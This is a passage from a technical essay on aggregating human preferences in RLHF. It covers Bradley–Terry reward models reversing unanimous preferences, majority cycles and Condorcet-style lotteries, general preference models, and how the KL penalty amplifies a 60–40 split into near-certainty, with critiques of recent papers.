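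For m answers, the smallest total slack is at most about ηm²/4. This guarantee is not very informative, because setting all the weights to zero and ranking the answers by slack alone achieves it. The slack also can't help with new answers, which have no slack of their own. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a second version that also penalises the linear part for each preference it fails to satisfy by the margin, and they evaluate the result without the slack.

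They tested this on data from the Habermas Machine, a project in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by language models. Each trial combined 500 questions, or 2,000 statements, with 768 fixed features per statement. The shares of preferences that each model reversed were:

| Method | Unanimous preferences | Other majority preferences |
|---|---:|---:|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% |
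| Smallest slack | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Slack plus penalty for violations | 0.44% | 1.72% |

The overall reversal rates imply that about a quarter of the roughly 3,000 pairs in each trial were unanimous. The Bradley–Terry model therefore reversed about 17 unanimous preferences per trial, while the best alternative reversed about three. Because the alternative is also linear, most of the Bradley–Terry model's errors came from how training set the weights, not from a limit on what linear rewards can express.

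The percentages come from the same questions the models were fitted to. With 768 weights and only four statements per question, the alternatives may have fitted noise in these rankings and might do no better than Bradley–Terry on new questions. Some of the reversed preferences may also not have been widely shared, since five people can agree by chance. If the public splits 70 to 30, this happens about 17% of the time.

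### Whether this happens in real reward models

Of these works, the Habermas Machine result comes closest to observing the failure, but none demonstrates it in a full reward model of the kind developers use for fine-tuning, where training changes the features as well as the weights. For this reason, Halpern and colleagues describe the linear model in their survey as a convenient special case. A linear model can do little if its fixed features hardly register warmth, but a network that trains its features can learn to represent warmth more strongly. The theorems for polynomials and small networks make it less likely that this flexibility removes the problem entirely, but they rely on answers placed specifically to cause it.

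Complete agreement is also rare in large groups. Halpern and colleagues defend studying it anyway, because a method that reverses a unanimous preference discards the strongest signal annotators can give. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that the result matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, as in Constitutional AI. Three principles such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness will often favour the same answer, and a developer would expect that answer to get the higher score.

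A direct test would need pairs with many labels each, such as the 25 per item in *Artificial Hivemind*. Researchers would have to train the reward model on near-unanimous pairs, confirm that it still reverses some of them, and then show that a model of the same size can order those pairs correctly without doing worse on the other unanimous pairs. Reversals on pairs outside the training data would not be enough, since any model makes mistakes on unfamiliar text.

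## Majority cycles among three or more answers

The reversals in the previous section came from shared parameters, so a model with a separate score for each answer would avoid them. But even that model can't match every majority preference when the preferences form a cycle, where one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. Whichever answer gets the highest score, a majority prefers one of the others.

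The smallest case needs only three annotators, each with a perfectly consistent ranking:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | A | B | C |
| Annotator 2 | B | C | A |
| Annotator 3 | C | A | B |

Annotators 1 and 3 prefer A to B, 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each answer therefore wins one comparison by two votes to one and loses the other by the same margin. Voting theorists call this the Condorcet paradox, after the French mathematician who described it in the 18th century.

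### What Bradley–Terry training does with a cycle

To predict a win probability of two thirds, the Bradley–Terry model needs a score gap of log 2, or about 0.69. A would have to lead B by that much, B would have to lead C, and C would have to lead A. But for any scores,

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

while the votes require these three gaps to add up to 2.08. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use this sum to work out how badly a single score per answer must misfit a set of preferences.

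Each answer's average win probability against its rivals is one half, so all three have equal Borda scores, and training fits equal scores to them. The reward model therefore predicts an even split on every pair, as it would if nobody could tell the three answers apart. Fine-tuning then leaves the policy producing the three answers in the same proportions as the starting model.

The scores are equal only if the dataset has the same number of comparisons for each pair. If it has twice as many comparisons of A with B as of either other pair, the model scores A 0.13 points above C, and C 0.13 above B. Doubling the comparisons of B with C instead would put B first, and doubling those of C with A would put C first. Majority voting on the labels increases the effect of the imbalance, raising A's lead over B in the first case from 0.27 to 0.84. A developer would conclude from these scores that annotators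 favoured A, but A ranks first only because the dataset has more comparisons of A with B.

### When scores can match every majority

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if no pair of answers is exactly tied, scores can give the majority's choice the higher value on every pair if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. The *Annals of Statistics* has accepted the paper, whose five authors also wrote *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*.

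Without a cycle, some answer beats all the others. It can take the highest score, the answer that beats all the remaining ones can take the next highest, and so on. Liu and colleagues also show that any longer cycle includes three answers that form a cycle themselves. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. Checking every set of three answers is therefore enough to tell whether there is a cycle.

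The theorem concerns only which answer wins each pair. Bradley–Terry also has to fit the sizes of the majorities, which is harder. If 70% of annotators prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 75% prefer A to C, there is no cycle, but under Bradley–Terry the first two figures imply that 84% prefer A to C. Even when some scores would order the answers as the majorities do, training may not find them, since the Borda ranking can disagree with majorities that are free of cycles.

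### How often random rankings produce cycles

If three annotators each rank three answers at random, the chance of a majority cycle is 12 in 216, or 5.6%. Each annotator can rank the answers in six ways, which makes 216 combinations. The three rankings above produce a cycle regardless of which annotator gives which ranking, so they account for six combinations, and the reverse cycle accounts for six more. Liu and colleagues report about 6% for three answers, but their figure is the share of all possible mixtures of the six rankings that produce a cycle.

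More answers create more opportunities. Ten answers contain 120 sets of three, so three random rankings of them produce an average of 6.7 cyclic sets. For n answers and at least three annotators, Liu and colleagues prove that

probability of at least one cycle ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The probability approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows.

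Random rankings would agree on only half of all pairs, so they poorly describe annotators like InstructGPT's, who agreed with one another 73% of the time. Liu and colleagues therefore prove a second version using the Luce model, which gives each answer a positive weight. An annotator picks a first choice at random, with each answer's chance proportional to its weight, then picks a second choice the same way from the remaining answers, and so on. Answers with larger weights tend to rank higher, but rankings still vary between annotators. If all the weights lie between two fixed limits, the probability of a cycle still approaches 1 exponentially, although the constants now depend on those limits and on the number of annotators.

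### Small panels and divided populations

The second theorem seems to show that cycles are almost inevitable even when people share a standard of quality, but it assumes a fixed number of annotators who all rank the same growing set of answers. With only three answers, the chance of a cycle depends on both the number of annotators and the reason they disagree:

| How people rank the three answers | Three annotators | Very many annotators |
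|---|---:|---:|
| At random | 5.6% | 8.8% |
| By a shared standard, with variation | 0.8% | 0% |
| In three equal camps: ABC, BCA and CAB | 22.2% | 100% |

The middle row uses a Luce model with weights of 9, 3 and 1. Each annotator prefers A to B with probability 75%, B to C with probability 75%, and A to C with probability 90%. Two such annotators agree on 69% of pairs on average, close to InstructGPT's figure. The majority cycles in this row disappear when enough people vote. In the last row, a large panel finds the cycle every time, but a small one usually misses it because two or three of its members happen to come from the same camp.

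The middle row follows a general rule. In the Luce model, the share of the population that prefers answer i to answer j is

λᵢ / (λᵢ + λⱼ)

where λ is an answer's weight. This is exactly the Bradley–Terry model with scores of log λ. The population therefore has no majority cycle at all, and the cycles in the second theorem arise because a small panel samples it imperfectly. In ordinary training data, different annotators judge different pairs, and a Bradley–Terry model with enough labels and a free score for each answer would recover the correct scores. Liu and colleagues conclude that models trained with RLHF will fail to represent human preferences effectively, but their theorem doesn't establish this for a population that follows the Luce model.

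Dong and colleagues wrongly say the result shows that cycles become nearly certain as the number of annotators grows. The result is about increasing the number of answers, and in the Luce model adding annotators makes cycles less likely.

The theorem is a good reason not to rely on a small panel to compare many answers. Suppose each annotator prefers one answer to any given rival 90% of the time. That answer wins a vote of three annotators against that rival 97.2% of the time, but among 100 rivals it will lose to about three on average. A language model can easily produce 100 plausible answers to a prompt, so a developer who assumes each small vote matches the public's preference will find cycles that don't exist in the public's preferences.

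### Looking for cycles in real judgments

Collecting more labels can't remove a cycle that comes from real disagreement between groups in the population, so it matters how common such cycles are. As evidence that they exist, Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard, but that study concerned an electorate, not judgments of a language model's answers.

Dong and colleagues looked for the effect in preference data. They divide a reward model's avoidable loss into embedding loss, which arises when the model's internal representation treats different answers as the same, and agreement cost, which arises when no scores fit the preferences between the answers it distinguishes. In the three-annotator case, a crude representation might treat A and C as identical, which hides the cycle but forces the model to predict an even split between them. A more detailed representation separates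 the two and exposes the cycle.

They tested this on joke ratings, sushi rankings, and human judgments of chatbot answers from MT-Bench. As the representation became more detailed, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose. Their sum was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail, which they take as evidence that a more detailed representation can make a reward model worse.

The experiment measures agreement cost, not the number of majority cycles. Agreement cost also includes cases like the 70%, 70% and 75% example, where the majorities are consistent but their sizes don't fit one set of scores. The claim about richer representations is also doubtful. Extra detail can't raise the lowest loss a model could reach on these preferences, because the model could ignore the detail and keep its old scores. If the total loss rises, it must be because of how the researchers fitted or restricted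 the scores.

Dong et al. and Liu et al. do not report how often majorities of annotators cycle over real answers to the same prompt. To measure this, several people would have to compare the same three answers in all three pairings. InstructGPT's contractors ranked up to nine answers at a time, but usually only one of them judged each comparison. The Habermas Machine data would be more useful, because groups of five people each ranked the same four statements. If those rankings were random, about 14% of groups would have no Condorcet winner, so a much lower figure would suggest that people share standards.

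### Inconsistent people and inconsistent AI judges

A single person can also give cyclic labels, and papers on majority cycles sometimes cite this as if it were the same problem. For example, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) supports a claim about varied human feedback partly with psychologist Amos Tversky's 1969 study of cycles in individuals' choices.

An individual's cycle may be just a mistake. Suppose an annotator ranks the answers A, B, C but clicks on the wrong one in 10% of comparisons, independently each time. Their labels will form a cycle for 9% of sets of three answers. Asking the same person again would usually correct the mistake, but asking again in the three-annotator case would produce the same cycle, because nobody made a mistake.

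Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the problem is often more fundamental than slips, because people sometimes answer a question without having an opinion on it, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. They cite a 1964 study by Philip Converse in which people's answers to the same political questions correlated only weakly over time. They want developers to test whether annotators give the same judgment on another day, with different wording or in a different order, before deciding how to combine judgments.

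Ghafouri and colleagues examined inconsistency in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset of judgments about harm. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Errors that cancelled out would not have moved the averages so far, and the researchers describe the inconsistency as biased in a particular direction. But the filter may also have removed people whose opinions differed from the rest, so the change doesn't prove that the filtered result is closer to what people want. These figures also don't measure transitivity, because someone can rate the same prompt differently on two days without ever producing a cycle.

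AI judges can produce cycles too. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset paper about long answers to questions, reports that AI judges violated transitivity in 4.7% to 15.3% of cases. If each case is a set of three answers, a judge with a consistent ranking would produce cycles at these rates if it made random errors on about 5% to 19% of comparisons. Coin flips would produce a cycle 25% of the time. These rates are a reason to distrust an AI judge's individual verdicts, but they are not evidence about whether groups of people have cyclic preferences.

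### Preference models that can represent a cycle

A developer can avoid the limits of a single score by training a model to predict the win probability for each pair of answers directly. Early versions read both answers at once. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies two drawbacks of this approach. The prediction can change when the order of the answers is reversed, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers. Comparing every pair among 100 answers takes 4,950 predictions, whereas a reward model needs 100 scores.

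Their general preference model reads each answer once and represents it as a list of numbers. In the simplest version, each answer is a point (x, y) on a plane, and the model replaces the score gap between A and B with

x(A) × y(B) − y(A) × x(B)

The logistic function converts this into a win probability, as in Bradley–Terry. The expression is positive when B lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from A. If A, B and C are a third of a turn apart, each 0.89 units from the centre, each answer leads the next by 0.69, which fits the three-annotator cycle exactly. If every answer has the same y, only the differences in x matter, and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. Zhang and colleagues prove that longer lists, which combine several such planes, can represent any pattern of win probabilities between 0 and 1.

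To test this, they looked for cycles of three answers in UltraFeedback, a dataset in which each answer has separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The comparisons within a cycle did not all use the same quality. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty. The four resulting datasets had between 216 and 363 examples. The general preference model predicted 100% of the labels correctly, and Bradley–Terry models predicted 50.0% to 62.9%.

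Bradley–Terry gives each answer a single score, so it can match at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, which limits its accuracy to 66.7%. It came within about five points of that limit on three of the four datasets, although Zhang and colleagues say it performed like random guessing. The test shows that the new model can learn a cycle, but it isn't evidence that people have cyclic preferences, because the researchers created the cycles by switching criteria.

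On ordinary preference data, the advantage is less clear. Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 pairs from an earlier Skywork dataset and tested them on RewardBench. With a small base model, Gemma-2B, average accuracy was 74.9% for Bradley–Terry and 82.3% for the general preference model. With the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was smaller, at 90.6% and 91.9%. Huang and colleagues later compared the two on the harder RewardBench 2, where the Llama-based models scored 70.10% with Bradley–Terry and 70.08% with the general preference model.

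The fine-tuned policies also gave mixed results. Zhang and colleagues found that policies trained with the general preference model had higher win rates than those trained with Bradley–Terry in all 12 comparisons judged by GPT-4-turbo, but their length-corrected win rates were lower in 10 of the 12. In one comparison, their answers averaged 3,249 tokens, against 1,969 for the Bradley–Terry version. Much of the apparent gain may therefore come from the judge's bias toward long answers.

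### Adding an ordinary score back

Huang and colleagues show that the general preference model, with a fixed number of planes, cannot always represent an answer that beats every answer in a cycle. Suppose three answers form a cycle and a fourth is better than all of them. On a single plane, an answer beats only those less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. The three answers in the cycle surround the centre, so the fourth cannot beat them all from any position. Adding planes solves this case, but Huang and colleagues prove that any fixed number of planes fails for some cycle.

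Their hybrid model adds an ordinary score gap to the cyclic term:

r(A) − r(B) + cyclic term for A and B

The fourth answer can now win with a high enough score, however complicated the cycle among the others. On RewardBench 2, the best hybrid version reached 70.95% with Llama-3.1-8B, less than one percentage point above Bradley–Terry. With Gemma-2B it reached 57.6%, compared with 55.9% for Bradley–Terry and 56.4% for the better of two general preference models.

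The size of the cyclic term measures how cyclic people's preferences are only if the points in the cyclic part average to zero. In a trained model, Huang and colleagues found an average of (0.13, −0.51), and they acknowledge that the cyclic term may be capturing some ordinary differences in quality. A large cyclic term therefore wouldn't prove that annotators' preferences formed a cycle.

### Choosing an answer by lottery

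Predicting every win probability correctly still doesn't determine what the policy should answer. Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in a paper of that name, chooses the policy π that achieves

max over π, min over π′, of P(π preferred to π′)

Here P is the probability that an annotator prefers an answer drawn from π to one drawn from a rival policy π′. The formula describes training as a game between two policies, and its solution is a policy that no rival can beat on average. In practice, a KL penalty also discourages both policies from moving away from the starting model, but the calculations below omit it.

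For the three-annotator cycle, suppose the policy gives the answers with probabilities a, b and c. Its win probabilities against rivals that always give the same answer are:

- against A: a/2 + b/3 + 2c/3
- against B: 2a/3 + b/2 + c/3
- against C: a/3 + 2b/3 + c/2

These three values always add up to 1.5, so the policy can avoid losing to any rival only if each value is one half, which happens when a, b and c are each one third. Voting theorists call this kind of distribution a maximal lottery.

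Ordinary training also produces each answer a third of the time if the starting model already does. If the starting model gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, training would leave those proportions unchanged because the three answers have equal scores. In 62% of comparisons, annotators would then prefer a rival that always answers C. Nash learning would instead move the policy to one third each.

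When the majorities in a cycle differ in size, the lottery gives the answers unequal probabilities. In the earlier example about Paris, 70% of annotators rank romance above art, 70% rank art above food, and 60% rank food above romance. In a cycle of three, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the lottery gives romance 40%, art 20% and food 40%.

Liu and colleagues value this method because it can preserve minority preferences without an explicit rule. They prove that the policy mixes several answers exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. With three annotators and bounded weights in the Luce model, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls roughly as 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of answers about halves it. The chance still approaches zero as the number of answers grows if a few annotators have arbitrary preferences, as long as enough of the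 others follow the model.

This again depends on the small panel. In the whole Luce population, the answer with the largest weight beats every other, and a policy trained on the population's win probabilities would give that answer every time. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, an answer wins 53%, 52% and 51% of comparisons against its three rivals, and the policy gives only that answer. In the college admissions example, the policy would never mention the Pell Grant, because 80% of students would rather not read about it. Even when answers form a cycle, the policy may leave some out. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, four answers form a cycle, but the lottery gives three of them a probability of one third each and never picks the fourth.

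The stronger argument for the lottery is that it resolves a cycle without favouring whichever pair the developer sampled most. Gölz and colleagues also find that Nash learning has the best possible worst-case guarantee on average utility.

### Randomness, cost and near-duplicates

A lottery can give different advice to two people who ask the same question, or to one person who asks it on different days. This is easier to accept for descriptions of Paris than for answers that recommend different treatments for an illness. Language models already vary their answers, though, and in the three-annotator case, for any fixed answer, two of the three annotators would prefer the same alternative. Showing several answers would avoid the random choice when users have time to read them.

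Training also takes more work, because the policy keeps changing and the developer has to generate and compare new answers in each round. Both Zhang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues prove that their training methods approach a solution of the game, but the proofs concern the average of the policies from every round. To use that average exactly, the developer would have to keep all the versions and pick one at random for each prompt. The final policy doesn't have the same guarantee, because in a cycle each round of training can move the policy towards the answer that beats the previous round's favourite.

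An exact maximal lottery handles duplicates well. If the developer adds an identical copy of the food description, the two copies can share food's 40%, and romance and art keep their probabilities. If everyone slightly prefers the original to the copy, the copy gets zero probability. But the lottery can switch abruptly between similar answers. If 51% of annotators prefer a reworded version of a Condorcet winner, and the reworded version also beats every other answer, it replaces the original completely. This does little harm when only the wording differs, but it means a small error in an estimated win probability can change every answer the policy gives.

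Methods that use less compute can lose the protection against duplicates. Some train the policy against a fixed opponent, usually the starting model, instead of solving the whole game. Each answer's value is then its average win probability against the starting model's answers, which is a weighted Borda score. A starting model that writes about food more often can therefore move art ahead of romance, as the copied food description did earlier.

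## A 60–40 split turned into near-certainty by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can nearly eliminate the answer a minority prefers, even when the reward model fits the preference split exactly. Suppose a user asks for something to do on a free Saturday. Answer A suggests a walk in the hills, and answer B suggests a museum. The starting model gives each answer half the time, and 60% of people prefer A. The fitted score gap is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, which correctly predicts that A wins 60% of comparisons. With a common setting of the KL penalty, the optimal policy suggests the walk more than 98% of the time.

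### Where the extra certainty comes from

Let d be the score gap, q the probability that the policy gives A, and q₀ the probability that the starting model does. With B's score set to zero, the usual objective of average score minus KL penalty becomes

q × d − β × [ q ln(q/q₀) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)) ]

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to q is zero, so

d = β × [ ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(q₀/(1 − q₀)) ]

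Rearranging gives the policy's odds of choosing A:

q/(1 − q) = q₀/(1 − q₀) × e^(d/β)

Here e^d is the ratio of votes, 1.5, so fine-tuning multiplies the starting odds of A by 1.5^(1/β). If those odds are even, A appears 60% of the time at β = 1, 69% at β = 0.5, and 98.3% at β = 0.1, where the odds are about 58 to 1.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive the same result and report that developers typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1. With β at 0.01, even a 51–49 split becomes 98–2.

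The policy chooses A more often than voters do because the objective rewards a high average score, not a match with the vote. Raising A's share from 60% to 98.3% adds 0.155 to the average score and 0.587 to the KL divergence. At β = 0.1, the penalty for that divergence rises by only 0.059, so the objective increases. At β = 1, the added penalty would exceed the gain in score. Nash learning can mix answers when majorities form a cycle, but here it would also give only A if the penalty were negligible.

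Fine-tuning also amplifies mistakes in the scores, as Halpern and colleagues warn in their survey. In the earlier example, the misspelled copy put B ahead of A by 0.31 points. At β = 0.1, that lead multiplies the odds of B over A by about 22.

Developers have a good reason to keep β small, which is that it helps remove bad answers. Suppose the starting model gives an excellent answer only 1% of the time and a poor one otherwise, and 95% of people prefer the excellent one. At β = 1, the fine-tuned model still gives the excellent answer just 16% of the time, while at β = 0.1 it almost never gives the poor one. But a β small enough to remove bad answers will also remove an answer that 40% of people prefer, such as the museum.

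These figures describe the policy that maximises the training objective, and a developer may stop training well before reaching it. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

### The starting model's bias

At β = 1 the policy matched the vote only because the starting model was evenly balanced. With other starting points, the same 60–40 vote gives:

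| Starting share of A | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 0.5 | Share at β = 0.1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 36.8% |
| 20% | 27.3% | 36.0% | 93.5% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 69.2% | 98.3% |
| 80% | 85.7% | 90.0% | 99.6% |

At β = 1, a starting model that rarely suggests walking will still rarely suggest it. Lowering β strengthens the optimisation and eventually overcomes that bias, but lowering it further pushes the share of walking suggestions past 60%. For a starting share of 20%, β = 0.23 would give the 60–40 split, but a prompt with a different starting share would need a different β.

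DPO has the same optimum because it fits the same score gap, expressed through the policy's probabilities. Replacing the labels with their majority vote removes the limit on that gap, so the optimum becomes a policy that always gives A, whatever β is.

### Preference collapse and a proposed repair

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls this failure preference collapse, the extreme case in which a fine-tuned model virtually disregards minority preferences. The paper stresses that this can happen even with a perfect reward model, and attributes it mainly to the starting model's bias. If the starting model gives an answer zero probability, no finite reward can make the fine-tuned model produce it. An appendix discusses small values of β and adds that β can also help correct a badly calibrated reward model.

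They propose that the policy should instead satisfy

π(y) = e^(r(y)) / (sum of e^(r(y′)) over all answers y′)

On the Saturday question, this gives A 60% of the time whatever the starting model did. To get there, they replace the KL penalty with a term R that depends on the policy's own probability for each answer. They prove that R produces the desired policy only if it has the form

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

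where C₁ and C₂ are constants for a given prompt and don't affect the optimum. Training therefore maximises the average of r(y) − log π(y). The average of −log π(y) is the policy's entropy, which is highest when the policy spreads its probability evenly. The objective equals a constant minus the KL divergence from the desired policy, so that policy is the best solution.

In practice, the starting model had kept the text readable. When Xiao and colleagues removed it from the objective for OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, perplexity was above 2,300, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text's words are, and fluent text usually scores low. A larger model, Llama-2-7B, sometimes repeated only the word "thank". Xiao and colleagues' explanation is that meaningless strings vastly outnumber sensible answers and the reward model doesn't score those strings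 reliably.

They therefore used −log π only for answers whose probability under the starting model met a threshold, and kept the ordinary KL penalty, with a weight of 1, for the rest. For each test prompt in HH-RLHF, they generated two answers and compared the policy's relative probability for them with the win probability implied by the reward model. The table gives the average KL divergence between these probabilities, using the best threshold in each case; zero is a perfect match. They applied β by dividing the reward scores by it.

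| Model | β | Standard RLHF | Repaired version |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.46 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 2.23 | 1.57 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.68 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.97 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1 | 1.17 | 0.89 |

The improvement ranges from 13% to 41%. The paper's headline range, 29% to 41%, uses the best result for each model.

Results from these small, old models are weak evidence about a current assistant, and Xiao and colleagues compared the policy with a reward model, not with people. The repair also didn't make the output more varied by their own measure, entropy. At β = 1 and a threshold of 0.3, Llama-2-7B's entropy fell from 1.05 under standard RLHF to 0.79 with the repair, while average answer length rose from 108 to 254.

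A deeper problem is that the method matches the probabilities of individual texts, not of opinions. Each extra word lowers a text's probability, so a long answer is usually far less probable than a short one, even though the model may express the same opinion in thousands of other wordings. Suppose the Saturday question has one possible answer about walking and ten about museums, and 60% of people prefer the walking answer to each museum answer. The matching policy would suggest the walk only 13% of the time. This is another version of the problem with duplicates. The KL penalty largely avoids it because the starting model already divides its probability among the wordings.

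Slocum and colleagues keep some of the starting model's influence. They split the KL penalty into two parts, one that encourages varied answers and one that discourages answers the starting model considers unlikely. Writing α for the weight of the first part and β for that of the second, the best policy's odds are

(starting odds)^(β/α) × 1.5^(1/α)

Standard training sets α equal to β. With α = 1, β = 0.1 and a starting share of 20%, A appears 57% of the time instead of 93.5%. But Slocum and colleagues got the best results with α between β and 1, and quality began to fall at higher values of α. They suspect noisy labels are the cause, since exaggerating the majority helps when dissenting labels are mistakes.

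In one test, fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B wrote 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. The version trained with ordinary DPO often reused the same name for the doctor. Making each word choice more random increased variety but also produced many non-words. Setting α to twice β increased variety by a similar amount, with much less damage to the text.

### Measured losses in newer models

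The most direct recent evidence on viewpoints comes from Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer's *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026). They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable actions that reflect opposite cultural values. The questions covered six pairs of values, such as individualism and collectivism. They fine-tuned separate copies of a model towards each side, then tested them on new questions, including some about work and family, topics they had left out of training.

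The experiments used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama-3.1. In every setup, models chose the trained side more and more often as training continued. With supervised fine-tuning, they chose it on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. The shift also appeared when models answered in their own words.

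The models also became worse at expressing the other side on request. Dierking and colleagues described one of the two values and told the model to answer accordingly. The base models could usually do this for both values, but after enough training they picked the trained side regardless of which value the instructions described. In most of these failures, the model also couldn't identify which answer matched the requested value. The models' ability to argue for the other side in free text declined later.

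Brief extra training on matching answers to values partly reversed this second loss. Llama-3.1's success at following both sides rose from near zero to over 90%, and the model largely kept its trained default. The matching questions were worded much like the test instructions, so some of the recovery may reflect practice with similar prompts.

The study's preference data always favoured the trained side, except in some RLHF runs with deliberately flipped labels, so the study doesn't measure how a model amplifies a 60–40 vote. A model that chooses the favoured side by default is doing what it was trained to do, but losing the ability to represent the other side is harder to defend.

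Two other studies measured how varied a model's answers were at each stage of training. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) examined OLMo-2-7B, an open model with public checkpoints, using ten answers to each of 300 prompts. Variety fell after supervised fine-tuning, again after DPO, and again after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared two lines of models, Think and Instruct, that went through the same three stages. Supervised fine-tuning alone removed 62% of the base model's diversity in Think and 38% in Instruct, averaged over 15 tasks. DPO then removed more from Instruct than from Think, which had less diversity left. On a few mathematics and coding tasks, DPO slightly increased diversity.

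These percentages measure differences in meaning, which can shrink while differences in wording grow. On creative writing prompts, Think's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Neither score shows whether a model has stopped expressing a minority opinion, because two stories can differ completely without expressing different opinions.

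### Separating optimisation from its inputs

The losses during supervised fine-tuning can't come from preference labels, because that stage doesn't use any. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think lost more because its example answers came from just two teacher models and were too alike. Preference tuning then starts from a model that already has a narrower range of answers. Jiang and colleagues found that different finished models give similar answers, but we can't tell from this at which stage the similarity arose.

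Annotators' tastes can further narrow the range of outputs. Suppose two opening lines for a story are equally good, but one sounds more familiar. The starting model gives the familiar line 80% of the time, and 55% of annotators choose it. Fine-tuning raises its share to 83% at β = 1 and to 97% at β = 0.1. Most of the imbalance was already present in the starting model, and the annotators' slight preference adds only a little at β = 1. With the stronger optimisation at β = 0.1, the same preference cuts the other line's share from 20% to 3%.

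To isolate the effect of optimisation in RLHF and DPO, Dierking and colleagues kept the labels and starting model fixed and changed only β, the strength of the penalty. After the same number of steps, models trained with a weaker penalty were less likely to follow instructions to take the other side. A result on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, also suggests that optimisation contributes to the narrowing. In the Instruct line, reinforcement learning removed a further 37% of the base model's diversity on these problems. That stage rewards answers checked for correctness, so annotators' taste in prose can't explain the loss.

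The fall in variety after DPO in OLMo-2-7B is harder to attribute to a single cause. It could reflect the value of β, a shared preference among annotators for certain phrasings, or the removal of bad answers. Repeating the DPO stage with the same labels and several values of β would help show how much of the fall is due to optimisation.

### When a policy should match the split

If 60% of annotators choose the right dose and 40% choose a wrong one, amplifying the majority view makes a medical assistant more reliable than one that gives the wrong dose 40% of the time. If the majority is wrong, amplification does equal harm, so the developer should check the dose instead of relying on the vote.

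Matching would be worse for dangerous requests. If 10% of annotators favoured answering one, a matching policy would comply one time in ten, and someone who asked 20 times would have an 88% chance of getting an answer. Xiao and colleagues recommend matching only for prompts that depend on personal opinion and have no single correct answer. Liu and colleagues also worry most about collapse on prompts that ask for opinions.

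Variety in methods is useful even when only one answer is correct. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a hard geometry problem where 60% of the preferred solutions use one technique and 40% use another, but only the second works. If the starting model uses both equally, a policy trained at β = 0.1 has only a 29% chance of trying the second technique at least once in 20 attempts. A policy that matched the 60–40 split would almost certainly try it. The developer can still check the final answer, whichever technique the policy uses.

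Matching also has a drawback on matters of taste. If the policy always suggests the walk, 60% of users get the answer they prefer. If it suggests the walk 60% of the time at random, only 52% do, because many people who want the walk are offered the museum. Matching helps the minority more when users can ask again. Over three tries, a matching policy has a 78% chance of suggesting the museum at least once, compared with 5% for the policy trained at β = 0.1.

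Matching the split therefore makes sense for low-stakes suggestions, story ideas and other requests where people want alternatives or where many users would otherwise get the same answer. It also makes sense when a developer uses a model to simulate a population. Xiao and colleagues mention a restaurant chain deciding whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish. If 60% of customers would choose the meat dish, a simulation in which 98% choose it would mislead the chain. Matching the annotators' split would help the chain only if the annotators resemble its customers.

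For political questions, a single answer that explains the main positions is usually better than one position chosen at random. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage and 10% choose lower taxes on the wealthy. A model that matched the survey could recommend the tax cut to one user in ten without mentioning the other proposals. A model that described all the proposals every time would give every user the same answer, but would leave out nobody's view.

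Dierking and colleagues propose letting the developer set a target mix of viewpoints for such prompts. They add a second penalty, with weight λ, for moving away from that mix. The resulting share of each viewpoint is proportional to

(share under ordinary RLHF)^(1 − a) × (target share)^a, where a = λ/(λ + β)

On the Saturday question, with a 60–40 target and β = 0.1, the walk's share falls from 98.3% to 90% at λ = 0.1 and to 68% at λ = 1. The relative frequency of wordings within each viewpoint doesn't change, which avoids the duplicate problem in Xiao and colleagues' method.

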